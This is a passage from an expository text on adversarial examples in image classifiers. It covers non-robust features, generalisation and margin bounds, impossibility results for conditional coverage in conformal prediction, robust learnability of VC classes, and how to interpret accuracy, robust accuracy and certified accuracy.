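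Goodfellow also rejects the idea that the problem is minor or easy to fix. Although adversarial examples almost never occur naturally, training on them had reduced the error on unaltered MNIST digits. Averaging several models, averaging several views of an image, weight decay and training with noise had all failed as defences. He considers it unsatisfactory to refuse to classify suspicious inputs, because a spammer would still benefit from messages that the filter declined to judge. He also says that errors are not confined to small pockets, because most arbitrary points are misclassified, and that one network confidently labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses. These inputs are far from any photograph, so they are weak evidence about errors close to one.

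By 2018, Goodfellow distinguished accuracy from security much as the sceptics did. Test accuracy rests on the assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and an attacker breaks both parts of it. The attacker can choose inputs that the distribution would almost never produce, and can send one successful input repeatedly, so that a classifier with 99% test accuracy is wrong every time.

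### Fragile features that accuracy rewards

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues go further than Shalizi and argue that ordinary training rewards some of the patterns that make a network unstable.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that it helps to predict the label. It is robustly useful if

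the average of [ the minimum of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ ]

is also positive. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It predicts the label on natural pictures, but an attacker can reverse it.

A small example shows why maximizing accuracy can lead a classifier to rely on such features. Suppose each input consists of two numbers with independent Gaussian noise. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Using only the first number gives an accuracy of 84%, and using only the second gives 98%. The most accurate rule weights each number by its average divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 40 and the accuracy is 98.7%. Its boundary is only about 0.125 from each class average, while the boundary would be 1 away if the rule used only the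 first number.

This boundary is tilted like those Tanay and Griffin described, but for a different reason. Here the extra direction carries most of the information about the class, while in their simplest example it carried none. Ilyas and colleagues analyse Gaussian classes of this kind and prove that training against L2 changes makes the classifier less sensitive to such directions. That reduces accuracy in their model, but they also describe similar data on which ordinary training finds a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

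The key experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether the changes in adversarial examples contain real information about the classes. The researchers took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a new class at random, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They gave the altered picture the new label. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged and most of the labels looked wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on the original, correctly labeled test pictures.

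| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, every picture of a given class received the same new label, so the visible content was consistently paired with a wrong label. The new network still did far better than chance, and it could have learned the right answers only from the tiny changes. This is strong evidence that those changes contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

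Ilyas and colleagues think this also explains why networks share errors. They trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also those most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mainly kept the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on that set produced a network with some robustness on the original test pictures. Shalizi, in his notebook *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), accepts that fragile features exist and generalise, but is less convinced that these more robust networks would resist new attacks. His caution is reasonable because new attacks have often defeated earlier defences, though Ilyas and colleagues tried several kinds of attack.

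Another objection is that the altered pictures may contain traces of the new class's robust features. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy when the new classes were random. Leakage is a poor explanation for the last row of the table, where the robust features favour the wrong class.

Preetum Nakkiran showed a more important limit by constructing adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features are therefore not the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how alien the fragile features are, since some may respond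 to small patterns that accompany the robust features people recognise.

These results support the view that an unstable network can be doing what its training rewards, but they do not make the instability acceptable. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a network to ignore fragile features must build that preference into the training.

### What generalisation bounds cover

A theoretical guarantee of stability, if there were one, would be in the theorems that relate training error to error on new examples. One family of these theorems depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label points on a line positive to the right of some threshold and negative elsewhere has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can give a single point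 either label, but they can't make the left of two points positive and the right one negative.

Suppose a class has VC dimension v, and a learner sees n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − α, every classifier f in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ (training error of f) + C × √( (v + ln(1/α)) / n ),

where C is a fixed constant. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, recall the standard result that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

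The bound covers only the ordinary risk, R(f). A class containing only the scattered classifier and the block classifier from the start has VC dimension 1, so the bound is as tight for both as it is for the threshold rules. Yet at a distance of 0.0005, the block classifier has a robust accuracy of 99.8% and the scattered classifier has 0%.

Bounds based on margins come closer to stability. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky limit a network's test error by the share of training examples with an output margin below γ, plus a term that grows with

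B × L / (γ × √n).

B is the typical length of an input, and L is the product of the layers' largest singular values, as in the calculation for AlexNet. The full term also contains logarithms and a factor that depends on other measures of the weights. A certified radius is proportional to γ/L, so the same ratio appears in both theorems. A large γ/L gives the network both a useful certified radius around most of its training examples and a better bound on its average error.

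A network can have a low test error without a large γ/L. With L at 790,000, an output margin of 10, inputs of length about 200 and a million training pictures, the expression above comes to about 16,000. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about such a network, even on average. Montasser and colleagues make a similar point about Xu and Mannor's theory, which uses stability on the training set to bound ordinary risk and therefore gives no guarantee about robust risk.

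### Why no method can promise a correct answer everywhere

An average can also hide differences between whole groups. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gives the example of a 5% error rate that averages 10% for men and 0% for women. He says that the usual guarantee from a held-out test set is "not example conditional at all".

His paper is about predictors that can return several labels and are wrong only if the correct one is missing. In conformal prediction, a learner sets aside some labelled examples and scores how well each fits the trained model. For a new picture, it returns every label except those that score unusually low compared with these examples. This keeps the average error rate at or below a chosen level, such as 5%, for any distribution.

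Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee the 5% limit for each individual picture for every distribution. The proof compares two possible worlds that differ only in a region around a new picture, so small that it holds only a billionth of the probability. The pictures in that region are all cats in the first world and all trucks in the second. With 50,000 training pictures, the chance that any falls in the region is at most 0.005%, so one can almost never tell from the training data which world is real.

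In the second world, the predictor must include "truck" at least 95% of the time to meet the limit. Since it receives nearly the same data in the first world, it must include "truck" about as often there. The same argument applies to every other label. With ten labels, the predictor must return at least 9.5 of them on average, which is too many to be useful.

The theorem has an exception for any single input with positive probability, because a large enough dataset would include it many times. Digital images technically fall under this exception because there are finitely many of them, but the exact same photograph hardly ever recurs, so the exception does not help in practice.

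In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) ask whether a weaker guarantee is possible. In their example, a doctor predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under age 25. The researchers therefore consider a guarantee that predictions will be right for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients.

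One way to meet it is to reduce the overall error rate to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell in one group of that size, its error rate would be 5%. But this requires very wide predictions, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. For a neighbourhood with a billionth of the probability, the same approach would require an overall error rate of 5 in 100 billion. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating an average or a median at each point.

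A guarantee is possible for groups fixed in advance. Vovk shows how to control the error rate for each true label by comparing a new example only with set-aside examples that have the label under consideration. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for chosen groups among the partial ways around the impossibility. Barber and colleagues construct a method for groups such as all patients within some distance of a given one, with a penalty that depends on how complex the collection of groups is.

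The theorems show that no one can guarantee *correct* answers at every point without assumptions about how labels vary. Stability can still be guaranteed, because a certificate concerns only the classifier and so holds for any distribution.

One such assumption is that tiny changes never alter a picture's class. If it holds, a training picture's label is also correct for every point within ε of it, so the training set already provides the right answers where the 2013 networks failed. On CIFAR-10, however, the distance from a test picture to the nearest training picture is typically more than twice the smallest gap between classes, so the assumption alone does not determine the test picture's label. It was therefore reasonable to expect a learning method to give correct answers around training pictures, but neither the training loss nor the theory of average error included that requirement.

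### What learning theory can promise about robust risk

Learning theory can offer a guarantee when robustness is the stated goal. Montasser and colleagues ask whether a learner that sees only unaltered examples can get its robust risk close to the lowest achieved by any classifier in a given class, whatever the distribution.

In ordinary learning, if a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension, choosing the one with the fewest training errors is enough. Adversarial training attempts the natural counterpart, which is to choose the one with the fewest *robust* training errors. But Montasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of VC dimension 1, every method that must choose a classifier from the class can fail to learn robustly, however many examples it has.

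The construction starts with a set of points whose neighbourhoods do not overlap, all labelled positive. Each classifier in the class labels every point positive except a few in some of these neighbourhoods. No two classifiers share a wrong point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. All of them are right on the original points, but each is fragile near a different selection of them. The training examples do not show which of the remaining points will matter, so a learner that must pick one classifier from the class can easily pick one that is fragile there. For any sample size, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some classifier in the class has no robust errors on that distribution.

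A learner can avoid this if it is allowed to output a classifier outside the class. In this construction, a majority vote among any three of the classifiers is correct everywhere, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

The general method also combines classifiers by voting. It selects small subsets of the training set and, for each subset, finds a classifier that is right on those examples under every allowed change. A procedure called boosting combines these classifiers, giving more weight to altered examples that earlier ones got wrong, until at least five-ninths of the votes are correct at every altered training example. A vote among fewer classifiers can then replace this one and still have a correct majority at each of those examples. A few training examples are enough to reconstruct the final classifier, so its success on all the others is evidence that it will do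 well on new ones.

With this method, Montasser and colleagues prove that every class with a finite VC dimension v is robustly learnable. If some classifier in the class has no robust errors, then reaching a robust risk of η takes on the order of v × v*/η examples, ignoring logarithms, where v* is a related measure called the dual VC dimension. For linear classifiers, v* grows in proportion to v, but in general it can be almost as large as 2^(v+1). A requirement that large is useless for a class as rich as the functions a modern network can represent. The method also assumes that the learner can find classifiers with no robust errors on a given set of examples, which nobody knows how to do reliably for large networks.

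Even this guarantee is an average, and it does not identify the pictures that have an error nearby.

### What a reported accuracy supports

Test accuracy estimates how often the classifier will be right on future pictures from the same source. A user who wants to know something else, such as how often it fails close to its training examples, needs a different measurement.

| Question | What to ask for | What to check |
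|---|---|---|
| Is it equally good on every kind of picture? | Accuracy for each class or group | How many test pictures each group has |
| Does it tolerate a noisy camera? | Random-perturbation accuracy | Whether the type and strength of noise match the camera's |
| Does it withstand a search for errors? | Robust accuracy | The distance limit and the attacks used |
| How much of its stability has a proof? | Certified accuracy | The radius and the measure of distance |
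| Can a small change alter this particular answer? | A certified radius for that picture | Whether the label is right, which the radius does not show |

Accuracy figures for groups of examples are less precise than the overall figure. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so by Hoeffding's inequality the accuracy for one class could be off by about 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for the whole test set.

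Choosing between an ordinary network and a robust one also requires an estimate of how often attacks will occur. If a share q of inputs are attacked and all errors are equally costly, the accuracy to compare is

(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

Goodfellow applied this to two ImageNet networks and found that the one trained with adversarial logit pairing was the better choice only if attacks made up more than about 7.1% of inputs. For the ordinary and PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks in PRBench, the break-even share under AutoAttack is about 19%. A stronger attack would lower the robust score and raise that share. The formula also assumes the attacker cannot choose which picture to alter. An attacker who can choose needs only one picture with an error nearby, and can keep sending the altered version while it works.
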